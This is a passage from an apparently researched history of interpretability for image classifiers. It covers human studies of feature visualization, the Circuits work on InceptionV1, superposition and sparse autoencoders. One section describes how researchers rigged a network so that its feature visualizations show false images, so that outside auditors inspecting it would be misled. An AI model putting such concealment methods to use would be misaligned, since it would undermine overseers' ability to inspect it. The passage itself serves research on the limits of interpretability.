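Almost three years passed before anyone measured how much people learn from these images about neurons inside a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants some images that activate an InceptionV1 neuron very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With synthetic images, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

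In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Participants who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who did not. Neurons that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples were unrepresentative.

The participants were judging photographs, which arguably gave photographs an unfair advantage over the synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues replied that this is the right test, because people want to explain how a network handles real pictures. They also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes of the neuron's range. The 82% is therefore close to the best the synthetic images can do, and is little evidence of how well they would work for pictures that activate a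 neuron moderately.

The experiment did not directly address the claim about causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different place. They placed the square to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the neuron more. For example, someone who knew that the neuron responds to eyes would pick the copy with the eyes visible.

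The study involved 323 online workers and the paper's two lead authors, and tested five conditions with 50 workers each. Workers who saw synthetic images were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, or a mixture of the two, did equally well, and those who saw no example images were right 60% of the time. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, scored 63%. The lead authors, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the workers. Synthetic images therefore gave people no measurable advantage over photographs in the one respect in which they were supposed to be better. But a square of fixed size is a crude way to cover part of a picture, and it may not fit the part that matters to a neuron.

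### A network built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined the images themselves and not people's use of them. They began by building a network whose visualizations are false. Suppose one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to feathers and another to donuts. The team added a small detector that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. They then wired up a new neuron as follows, with k a very large number:

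donut path = ReLU(donut − k × detector)

feather path = ReLU(feather − k × (1 − detector))

new neuron = donut path + feather path.

For a photograph of a feather, the detector outputs 1. If k is 1,000, the feather neuron's activation is 8 and the donut neuron's is 0.2, then the donut path outputs ReLU(0.2 − 1,000) = 0 and the feather path outputs 8, so the new neuron's activation is 8. During feature visualization, the detector outputs 0, which shuts the feather path and opens the donut path. The search then produces an image of a donut, even though the neuron responds only to feathers in real photographs.

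The team did this for every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 and could make each neuron's visualization show another neuron's image, or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needed no detector, because synthetic images drive a neuron far beyond the level any photograph reaches. The team added components to another network that stay at zero below that level. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, with no change in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, cannot rely on feature visualization to inspect a network that someone else has trained.

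Few networks are rigged, so the team also checked an ordinary InceptionV1. A good synthetic image for "cat" should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. The team measured this similarity on a scale where two photographs with the same label score 1 and two with different labels score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored close to 0 against photographs with their own label. The similarity rose only in the last third. This casts serious doubt on synthetic images that represent whole labels, but the team did not run the check on images for neurons in earlier layers, such as the curve detectors.

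Suppose an observer knows which images give a neuron its highest activation, 1, and its lowest, 0, and wants to predict its activation for a new photograph. Always guessing 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For every neuron, there is another with the same two images for which the prediction is off by at least 0.5. The observer cannot even be sure whether the activation will be closer to 1 or to 0. Knowing that the function is a trained neural network does not help. Guarantees require much stronger assumptions, such as that the activation is a linear function of a single input.

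The proof is about the worst case. Borowski's participants got 82% right with synthetic images, so the neurons in a real network behave better than that. But the proof still means that a visualization can't be trusted without other evidence.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still advise using the method, but to explore rather than confirm, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs. Mordvintsev and colleagues, for example, found that images synthesized for "dumbbell" always included a muscular arm, which suggested that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without one. In *Feature Visualization*, a single image made one neuron look like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, but further images, generated to differ from one another, suggested that it detected fur texture. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar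 texture and colour. The case of the doctors and nurses is the best example, because the team acted on the hypothesis and accuracy improved.

Heat maps are still widely used. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes Grad-CAM as the standard and lists applications in diagnosing glaucoma, pneumonia and COVID-19. It also cites a study of chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM and other common methods often failed tests of reproducibility or of sensitivity to the weights. Passing the scrambling test on ImageNet photographs evidently does not guarantee passing it on medical images. Nguyen and colleagues add that the field has no agreed measure of a map's quality, and that a map shows where the important pixels are but not whether the network treats them as a bird's beak or just a bright area.

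Some researchers now routinely use the scrambling test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to produce its own heat maps, applies the test to those maps, and reports that they change considerably. Feature visualization is also still current. Wan and colleagues list it with heat maps among the main ways of explaining a classifier, and warn that explanations can raise or lower people's trust.

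### How long the tests took

| Method | Introduced | Tested | Delay in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | December 2013 | October 2018 | 4.8 | Changes when weights are scrambled |
| Guided Backpropagation | December 2014 | October 2018 | 3.8 | Almost unchanged |
| Grad-CAM | October 2016 | October 2018 | 2.0 | Changes |
| Feature visualization, 2017 version | November 2017 | October 2020 | 2.9 | Helps people, but less than photographs do |
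| The same, for its claim about causes | November 2017 | June 2021 | 3.6 | No advantage over photographs |
| The same, for similarity to real pictures | November 2017 | June 2023 | 5.6 | Fails in the first two thirds of the layers |

Each of the last three delays would be almost four years longer if counted from 2013, when the first synthetic images for ImageNet labels appeared. But the dates make the field look a little slower to question its methods than it was, since Selvaraju and colleagues published tests along with their method, and a few researchers had criticized the deconvnet and its relatives by 2016.

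The tests took years to appear, even though they were not technically difficult. Scrambling a network's weights takes a few lines of code, and Borowski's first experiment needed ten people. The pictures looked right, and for several years that was enough for most users. An explanation that looks convincing still needs to be tested. If a forecast counts explanations of language models as progress from the day they are published, and some later fail, it will place that progress several years too early.

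Between 2013 and 2023, researchers could produce a heat map for any single decision of a classifier, and they produced synthetic images for every neuron in InceptionV1. Neither method accounted for the network's weights or explained how the network gets from the highlighted pixels and features to an answer.

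## Reverse-engineering InceptionV1, 2017 to 2021

Researchers can interpret a weight only when they know what the neurons at both ends respond to. They could provisionally name each neuron in InceptionV1 using the synthetic images that came with *Feature Visualization* in 2017. In 2018 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began using such images to interpret the weights.

A small team at OpenAI then studied the network neuron by neuron. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons by the team's count, which is a lot for one person to study but manageable for a group. Between March 2020 and April 2021, the team and its collaborators published nine articles on the work in the online journal Distill, under the heading "Circuits". These articles are the decade's most complete attempt to explain one real image classifier from its weights.

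### Three claims about networks

The series opened with *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues made three claims. Features are the basic units of a network, and each corresponds to a direction in a layer, often a single neuron. Weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third claim, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

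The team described all three claims as speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong. If universality holds, work on one network gives researchers a head start on the next. If it doesn't, circuits research could continue, but much more slowly. Researchers would have to choose a few important models and hope that their makers stopped replacing them every year.

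Olah and colleagues also wanted claims that an experiment could refute. They thought interpretability researchers often studied whether a method was useful to people and neglected whether its claims about a network were true. Editing the weights can refute a claim about a small circuit, but such a claim covers very little of what the network does.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is entirely about ten neurons in the fifth layer, which the team called 3b. Most researchers accepted that first-layer neurons detect edges, but many doubted that later neurons detect anything as definite as an ear. The team therefore chose curves, which are more complex than edges but simpler than ears. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input for the team to trace every connection back to the pixels.

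Images synthesized to activate these neurons always showed curves, even when the team also optimized the images for variety. Synthetic images show only what activates a neuron most strongly, so the team also collected photographs from the whole range of one neuron, number 379. Its weighted sum before ReLU averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. The photographs that activated it most contained curves at its preferred angle. Weaker activations came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines or pictures without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle.

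Cammarata then sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and pictures with no curve. Nearly all the strongest activations came from curves. Strong activations are very rare, however, so the team also asked how much each level of activation adds to the neuron's average output:

contribution of a level = activation × probability of that activation.

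For example, an activation of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 cases contributes 0.1, as much as an activation of 10 that occurs once in 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

The other 45% is the weakest point in the case. The team attributed it to labelling mistakes and to noisy pictures that activated the neuron by accident. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had started to see afterimages and found faint curves hard to judge. To check, the team synthesized images from the fourth-layer neurons that had influenced neuron 379, and subtle curves appeared in many of the pictures that Cammarata had labelled as having none. This shows that earlier detectors responded as if to a curve, but doesn't quite show that the pictures contained one.

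The team also drew curves, because photographs do not come with measurements of radius and angle. Some drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. Each neuron responded to its own range of angles, and together the ten covered most of the circle, with two large gaps. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, partly fill these gaps.

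The curve detectors also responded weakly to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape with the right orientation. The team tested this possibility with drawings of angles. The neurons responded most to angles that resembled their preferred curve, and rounding the corner step by step raised the activation further. The label "curve detector" is therefore accurate, but it isn't enough to predict the exact response to a given curve, because barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

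### How edges become curves

The weights show where these responses come from. The third layer has tiny curve detectors, and the fourth, called 3a, has larger ones. A fifth-layer neuron adds up the activations of earlier detectors along an arc, with positive weights for those that detect lines or smaller curves running in the arc's direction.

Suppose that such a neuron has five points on its arc. At each point it has a weight of 0.5 from an earlier detector that matches the arc and −0.5 from one for the opposite angle. A matching curve that gives the first detector an activation of 4 at every point produces a sum of

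5 × 0.5 × 4 = 10.

A straight edge that activates the same detector at only two points produces 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4. A curve bending the other way activates the opposite detector and produces −10, which ReLU sets to 0. The real neurons likewise respond strongly to matching curves, weakly to edges and not at all to opposing curves.

Some curve detectors in the third and fourth layers respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the team called an echo. The negative weights probably also explain why the echoes are gone in the fifth layer.

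The published diagrams simplify the path from the fourth layer to a fifth-layer curve detector. The network first condenses the fourth layer's neurons into a smaller number and then applies the 5 by 5 grids of weights. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them.

### Setting the weights by hand

Someone who understands how the curve detectors work should be able to build one. Olah wrote a small program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to this scheme, and Cammarata expanded it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) presented the finished version, which has hundreds of neurons in five layers and around 50,000 weights, none of them learned from data or copied from InceptionV1.

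Choosing 50,000 weights one at a time would be impractical. The program could fill them in because the neurons come in families whose members differ mainly by a rotation, so the weights for one angle can serve as a template for the others. The team called this symmetry "equivariance". It reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000 weights.

The team then tested the hand-made curve detectors and InceptionV1's own on drawings of curves with many radii and angles, and both sets activated about the same. Unlike the originals, the hand-made detectors did not handle varied colours and textures well.

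This is the best evidence in the series, because a badly mistaken account of the circuit probably wouldn't produce working curve detectors. It shows that the scheme is sufficient to detect curves, but some of the smaller weights it leaves out presumably help with colour and texture. The circuit is also a small part of the network, since 50,000 weights are equivalent to 0.7% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million.

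### A feature nobody expected

Anyone might guess that a vision network contains curve detectors, so success in understanding them is weak evidence that researchers can understand features they would not have thought of. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) addresses this worry by describing 15 neurons in the fourth layer that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. This pattern often occurs in photographs where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background.

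The largest weights into all 15 neurons come from the same two groups of third-layer neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to smooth ones. In a neuron that detects fine detail on the left, the fine-texture group has positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right, and the smooth group has the reverse. Other members of the family have the same arrangement at different angles. The fifth layer uses these neurons mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 fifth-layer neurons most strongly connected to them, eight detect boundaries of some kind.

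The series treated deeper circuits more briefly. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit across four layers. Some of its neurons detect dog heads facing left, and others detect those facing right. Each side suppresses the other, and later neurons respond to both. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result links a circuit to the network's final answer, which the experiments on curves did not do.

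Another neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of a patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues proposed that this saves neurons, because cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in a picture and later layers can tell them apart. They called this superposition and used it to explain neurons such as the one that responds to both cats and cars.

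### The same features in other networks

*Zoom In* called its evidence for universality "anecdotal". Olah and colleagues had seen both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG-19 and a 50-layer network of another design. The examples in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* come from four networks, and all lie between 29% and 33% of the way from input to output. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the 50-layer network, the detectors also combine a fine-texture group with a smooth group, as in InceptionV1. A version of AlexNet trained on scenes probably has a few high-low frequency detectors too.

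In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described networks with different designs and data as "literally learning the same weights". The published articles support a narrower claim. They document matches for two families of early-layer neurons in convolutional classifiers trained on photographs, and the team found these matches by searching for them. A stronger test would pick neurons at random and count how many have a counterpart in other networks. It remained unknown whether circuits for dog heads or cars, which are closer to a classifier's purpose, also recur across networks.

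### How much of the network the team explained

The team counted each branching block of InceptionV1 as one layer, which gives 12 layers instead of 22. In its overview of the first five layers, the team described many of the neuron families as groupings made for convenience and left some neurons without a clear category. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. The table shows the shares calculated from these figures.

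| Group of neurons | Number | Share of network |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted into families, layers 1 to 5 | 1,056 | 11% |
| Understood "quite well", all layers | about 3,000 | 30% |
| of these, in layers 1 to 5 | about 845 | 8% |
| of these, in layers 6 to 12 | about 2,155 | 22% |
| High-low frequency detectors, layer 4 | 15 | 0.15% |
| Curve detectors, layer 5 | 10 | 0.1% |

The 30% figure is the team's own judgement of how well it understood what neurons respond to, so it measures grade 1. Coverage at grade 2 is much lower, at a few per cent of the network, nearly all of it in the first five layers. The hand-made circuit accounts for hundreds of neurons, and the articles explain a few more families, including detectors for small circles, triangles and parted fur. In layers 6 to 10, the weight-level accounts cover isolated groups such as the dog heads and cars. The articles trace no circuit through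 the last two layers to a label, so none of this work reaches grade 3. Olah wrote in his slides, "Presently, no human being understands any non-trivial neural network".

Even the best-studied layers contained features that the team had missed. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers and found additional curve detectors, each a combination of neurons, that filled several of the gaps between the known angles. One neuron that responds to curves at two angles split mainly into two features that each respond to one angle and a weaker feature that responds to both. A second-layer neuron that the team could not categorize split into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex edges. Gorton presented these as examples from a very early study and did not measure how common they are. They still show that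 a list of well-labelled neurons can leave out features, even in the layers where neurons are easiest to understand.

### Clean examples and rival labels

Curve detectors are probably the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1, and the team chose them partly because they were easy to study, so other circuits may not be as clean. The team expected this concern and let readers of its overview click on any neuron in the first five layers to see its strongest connections, rather than rely on the selected examples. Olah and colleagues also wrote that, after spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, they were convinced that the typical neuron, or sometimes a combination of neurons, is understandable.

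Those answers support the labels more than the circuits. Borowski's participants did about as well on randomly chosen neurons as on hand-picked ones. But inspecting a neuron's weights is not the same as explaining them, and the series did not take a random sample of neurons and count how many had a readable circuit. The curve detectors therefore show that the weights can be read in a favourable case, but we don't know how favourable that case is.

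A label can also be wrong in a way that more examples will not reveal. In the 2020 talk, Olah discussed a neuron that fires for dog heads and asked how anyone could know it was not detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. His answer was feature visualization, which produced a synthetic image with a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head. This suggested that the neuron required the combination to fire. The evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2020, given how synthetic images later performed in Zimmermann and colleagues' test of causes.

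Olah (2023) conceded in *Interpretability Dreams* that researchers can easily find misleading evidence for plausible guesses about a network. If a layer has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for dog heads, a researcher looking for a dog-head detector will still find a combination of neurons that predicts dog heads very accurately. Olah's remedy is to trace claims back to circuits, where researchers can settle them by examining the weights.

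The team did this for its most prominent examples. It tested curves against angles, and it showed that high-low frequency detectors also fire where there is no boundary between objects, which rules out "boundary detector" as a label. *Curve Detectors* also describes a sixth-layer neuron that looked like a curve detector with odd side effects until photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans. Most of the 3,000 neurons received far less scrutiny. The team labelled one fifth-layer neuron as detecting whiskers pointing left, while the automatic method of Bau and colleagues had matched it with cats. Such disagreements matter little for a catalogue of neurons, but a great deal for explaining the next layer in terms of this one.

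### The work and why it stopped

*Zoom In* has six authors. If all six had worked only on this research from the start of 2018 until April 2021, they would have put in about 20 person-years. The true figure is probably lower because some of them mainly built software. By 2020, about ten researchers at several institutions were also working on circuits projects. Understanding the curve detectors alone took months, though the team had expected it to take a week. Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the detectors formed a family, and the article on their weights appeared in January 2021.

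The team replied that such thoroughness was optional. *Curve Detectors* reports that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that feature visualizations and photographs are usually enough to understand a family's main function. That is plausible for labeling a family, but less reassuring for anyone hoping to account for a whole network, because the team spent those months gathering the kind of evidence that separates grade 2 from grade 1.

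The series ended with most of the network unexplained, as Olah and others took up language models at Anthropic. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They noted that language models were increasingly used in the real world and hoped that reverse-engineering them would help explain current safety problems and anticipate future ones. The Circuits articles had attempted this for vision models, they wrote, but there was no comparable project for language models.

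The original project also faced a technical obstacle in polysemantic neurons, which Gorton calls a roadblock. In 2023 Olah still described superposition as the central problem, by then in language models. Distill (2021) announced a hiatus in July, after its editors had come to doubt that it should continue as a journal. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) attributes the closure largely to burnout. The hiatus came three months after the last Circuits article, so it cannot have caused the work to stop, though it removed the obvious place to resume it.

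This period therefore ends in 2021 because the main researchers changed subject. A forecast that uses its length as the time needed to understand InceptionV1 will be too optimistic.

Between 2017 and 2021, the team sorted 1,056 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons into families, judged that it understood about 3,000, and explained the weights of a few hundred. It did not explain most of the later layers or any complete path from pixels to a label.

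## The unreadable late layers of InceptionV1, 2020 to 2026

By Olah's figures from 2020, the Circuits team understood only about 24% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last seven layers. Many of the others looked polysemantic. Over the next six years, most researchers attributed this to superposition and built tools to undo it. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped develop that explanation, argued that it was wrong.

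### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known polysemantic neuron, number 55 in the tenth layer (4e), fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues thought researchers could still study such a neuron by describing each case in which it fires separately. But they hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a trained network into one whose neurons each have a single meaning, or to train networks that never develop polysemantic neurons.

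Their explanation, superposition, was based on a circuit Olah and Cammarata had found in 2019, which seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons. Cammarata now writes that it was the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw.

If a network uses one neuron for both cars and dogs only because the two rarely appear in the same place, it could have paired cars with birds or shoes instead. The neuron's meanings would then be nearly arbitrary, and studying it more closely would not reveal a common theme.

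### Three features in two dimensions

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer gives each feature its own direction and represents more features than it has neurons.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose that a layer has only two numbers in which to record three features, and uses these directions:

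car = (1, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87).

When a car appears, the layer contains (1, 0). A later neuron can look for each feature by using its direction as weights and then applying ReLU:

car: (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1

dog: (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5, which ReLU sets to 0

boat: (−0.5 × 1) + (−0.87 × 0) = −0.5, which ReLU sets to 0.

The later neurons get the right answer for all three features, even though neither number in the layer has a meaning of its own. For instance, the second number is positive for dogs and negative for boats.

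Errors occur when features appear together. A car and a dog in the same place add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the later neurons detect each at about half strength. If all three features appear, they cancel out to (0, 0), and the later neurons detect none of them.

This matters more when the features are common. If each appears independently in 1% of places, at least one appears in about 297 places out of 10,000, and two or more appear together in only about 3. The layer is therefore right in about 99% of the places that contain any of them. If each feature appears independently in half of all places, the layer is wrong in about 57% of the places that contain any of them.

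A real layer has hundreds of neurons, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer that wide could in principle hold far more features than it has neurons, with little interference between any two features.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* also lists other ways mixed neurons could arise. Training might settle on an imperfect solution that happens to mix features, or a network might use one neuron for features that often occur together. A neuron might also compute something useful that researchers have no word for. The post does not demonstrate any of these in a real network, and it describes superposition as a probable cause of much of the polysemanticity that researchers see. Cammarata later made a similar case against superposition.

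### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the cause, researchers have to recover the features before they can study the network's circuits. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. Among other remedies, *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) split a polysemantic neuron according to the circuits that matter for each of its meanings.

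A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations, written as a list x, and approximates them as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, which cannot be negative, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the feature activations, to make this loss as small as possible:

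loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of each direction and λ is the weight of the penalty.

The three-feature example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose that the autoencoder has already learned the directions for car, dog and boat, and that the layer contains (1, 0). Feature activations of 1, 0 and 0 reproduce this exactly. So do activations of 2, 1 and 1, because

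2 × (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) + (−0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0).

Both sets of activations give zero error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. Training therefore favours the first, which represents only a car.

The same penalty can produce a feature that the network does not have. If cars and dogs often appeared together, the penalty would be 2λ each time the autoencoder represented them with separate car and dog features. The autoencoder could halve the penalty by learning a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), for the combination. A researcher would then find a car-with-dog feature that the loss function had created.

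### What the method found in InceptionV1

Gorton used sparse autoencoders to revisit the layers that the Circuits team knew best. Gorton trained them on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, about five billion in total, counting repeats. The autoencoder for the first layer had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, and those for the fourth and fifth layers had eight times as many.

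Gorton identified the missing curve detectors using the same kind of drawings as the Circuits team. Another neuron, in the fifth layer, detects boundaries between objects but responds more strongly when one side has fur. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one for boundaries with fur.

The two-angle curve neuron was a harder case because one of its features still responded to both angles. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had failed and trained two more with a larger λ. The double feature weakened and the single-angle features strengthened. This fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

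InceptionV1 divides most of its layers into parallel branches that process patches of different sizes. Gorton had trained on only one branch of the fourth layer and one of the fifth to save computing time, assuming that each feature would stay mostly within a branch. Later training on the whole fifth layer showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch Gorton had studied, so the first search must have missed some features.

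None of this settled whether the late layers could be understood. Gorton's preliminary work on them measured only how features were spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) described a circuit from the seventh layer to the ninth. Features for animals facing left and right feed a feature for animal faces, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and for dog legs. This resembles the dog-head circuit that the Circuits team had found without an autoencoder.

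### Cammarata's rereading

By October 2026 Cammarata had concluded that researchers did not need to unfold the network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, attributes InceptionV1's mixed neurons to flaws in the network's design and in the tools for studying it.

In this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) reports that fox faces and some flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes usually suppress it. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata's team changed how it synthesized images. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the older search tended to add whiskers and fur, making the neuron look like an animal detector. The new search has to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce. The team also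 looked at what pushes the neuron's weighted sum furthest below zero, as the Circuits team had done for curve detectors.

The V shape is a plausible label and specific enough to test. A drawing of a V with no cat or car should activate the neuron, and rounding off the point should weaken the response, as sharpening a curve into a point did for the curve detectors. The label would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

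Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that connected cars with dogs. 雷峰网 reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. The team traced the signals through the circuit, switched parts of it off, and found that the car signal picks up the information "facing forward" and then continues into circuits for recognizing both cars and dogs. Superposition also requires a later neuron that combines the dog neurons' outputs to recover "car". "But nothing reads that combination", Cammarata writes. He knows of no other published circuit of the kind that superposition predicts.

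This is the strongest part of the argument because it concerns the original network and the circuit that introduced the hypothesis. It removes the main example of superposition in InceptionV1, but it cannot show that the other late layers contain no examples. Researchers had found this one supposed case without a systematic search, so its failure is weak evidence of how many others there may be.

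### A cleaner network

The essay's most striking result comes from a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with about as many weights as InceptionV1, which Cammarata trained on the same data. Like a transformer, it has residual connections, so each block of layers adds its output to a running total. Cammarata judges 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer to be easily interpretable, compared with almost none in InceptionV1's last layer.

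The shares that people have reported for late layers vary enormously, partly because different people judged them by different standards.

| Network and layers | Who judged | Share understood |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth layer | Raters checking written descriptions | 76% |
| InceptionV1, layers 6 to 12 | The Circuits team in 2020 | about 24% |
| InceptionV1, last layer | Earlier estimate reported by 雷峰网 | about 5% |
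| ConvNeXt, last layer | Cammarata | 99 to 100% |

Cammarata also trained versions of the redesigned network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly understandable. In a small version, one neuron might detect many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for specific kinds. If networks mixed unrelated things whenever they ran short of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to understand.

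In another experiment, Cammarata created a more severe shortage of neurons by cutting the fifth layer of InceptionV1, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. No residual connection lets information bypass that layer. 雷峰网 reports that all ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing the original ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to various round shapes.

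That result is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons always leads to arbitrary mixtures, but the superposition hypothesis does not predict mixtures under every shortage. A network gains from packing features into shared neurons only if those features rarely occur together, and curves are common. One of the original curve detectors fires in about 11% of cases. If the car, dog and boat in the example were that common, the layer would err in about one in nine of the places that contain any of them, instead of one in 100. Early layers may therefore be a poor place to look for superposition. Reducing the number of neurons in a late layer, where features are rarer, would be a better test.

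### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's rival explanation for mixed neurons, which he calls recursive generalization, is that during training a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers and might then extend to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

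The illustration also shows the weakness of the idea, because almost any two things can be connected with enough intermediate steps. A plausible chain is therefore poor evidence that a neuron developed that way. Training records can provide better evidence. If Cammarata is right, each new response should begin close to one the neuron already has, whereas if superposition is right, an unrelated response could appear at any point. Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons grow during training and has seen the pattern he expects everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, the deep layers were still messy, but the least legible neurons he could find turned out to be adding reasonable responses close to ones they already had.

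Even a neuron with related meanings can be hard to use in explaining a circuit. Suppose flowers and broccoli both activate a neuron that feeds a later one. The weight between the two neurons does not show which meanings the later neuron uses. A researcher still has to find that out, regardless of whether the meanings came together through superposition or gradual growth.

Gorton's missing curve detectors challenge both explanations. If neurons are the natural units, it is odd that an autoencoder found well-defined detectors at angles that had no neuron. But angle is continuous, so a curve halfway between the preferred angles of two neurons can activate both a little, and an autoencoder may list that combination as a separate feature. Such a feature would not need superposition, and the number of curve detectors would depend on how finely someone divided the circle. 雷峰网 reports that Cammarata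 found autoencoder features several times broader than the neurons, while Gorton's examples were narrower. The discrepancy may come from different layers or settings, and resolving it would require a direct comparison on the same neurons.

### How much the new network proves

The 99 to 100% figure is Cammarata's own judgement. When discussing a similar figure for language models, he warns that such numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing". For example, foxes, flames and cars count as one thing if "V shape" is the right label for them, and as three if it isn't.

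Such judgements can easily go wrong. In the early work on AlexNet, pictures selected by random mixtures of neurons also looked coherent to people. A fair test would give outside raters both neurons and random mixtures from the redesigned network, without telling them which was which. The raters could also try to predict which new photographs activate each neuron, as Borowski's participants did. The essay's companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, includes a comparison with random directions, but for language models.

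The neurons in the last layer may also be unusually easy to name, because the layer feeds the scores for 1,000 labels and training pushes its neurons to resemble those labels. Naming a neuron that fires for streetcars reveals almost nothing about how the network recognizes them. Cammarata's claim that the network is legible all the way through is therefore more important than the 99% figure, and harder to check.

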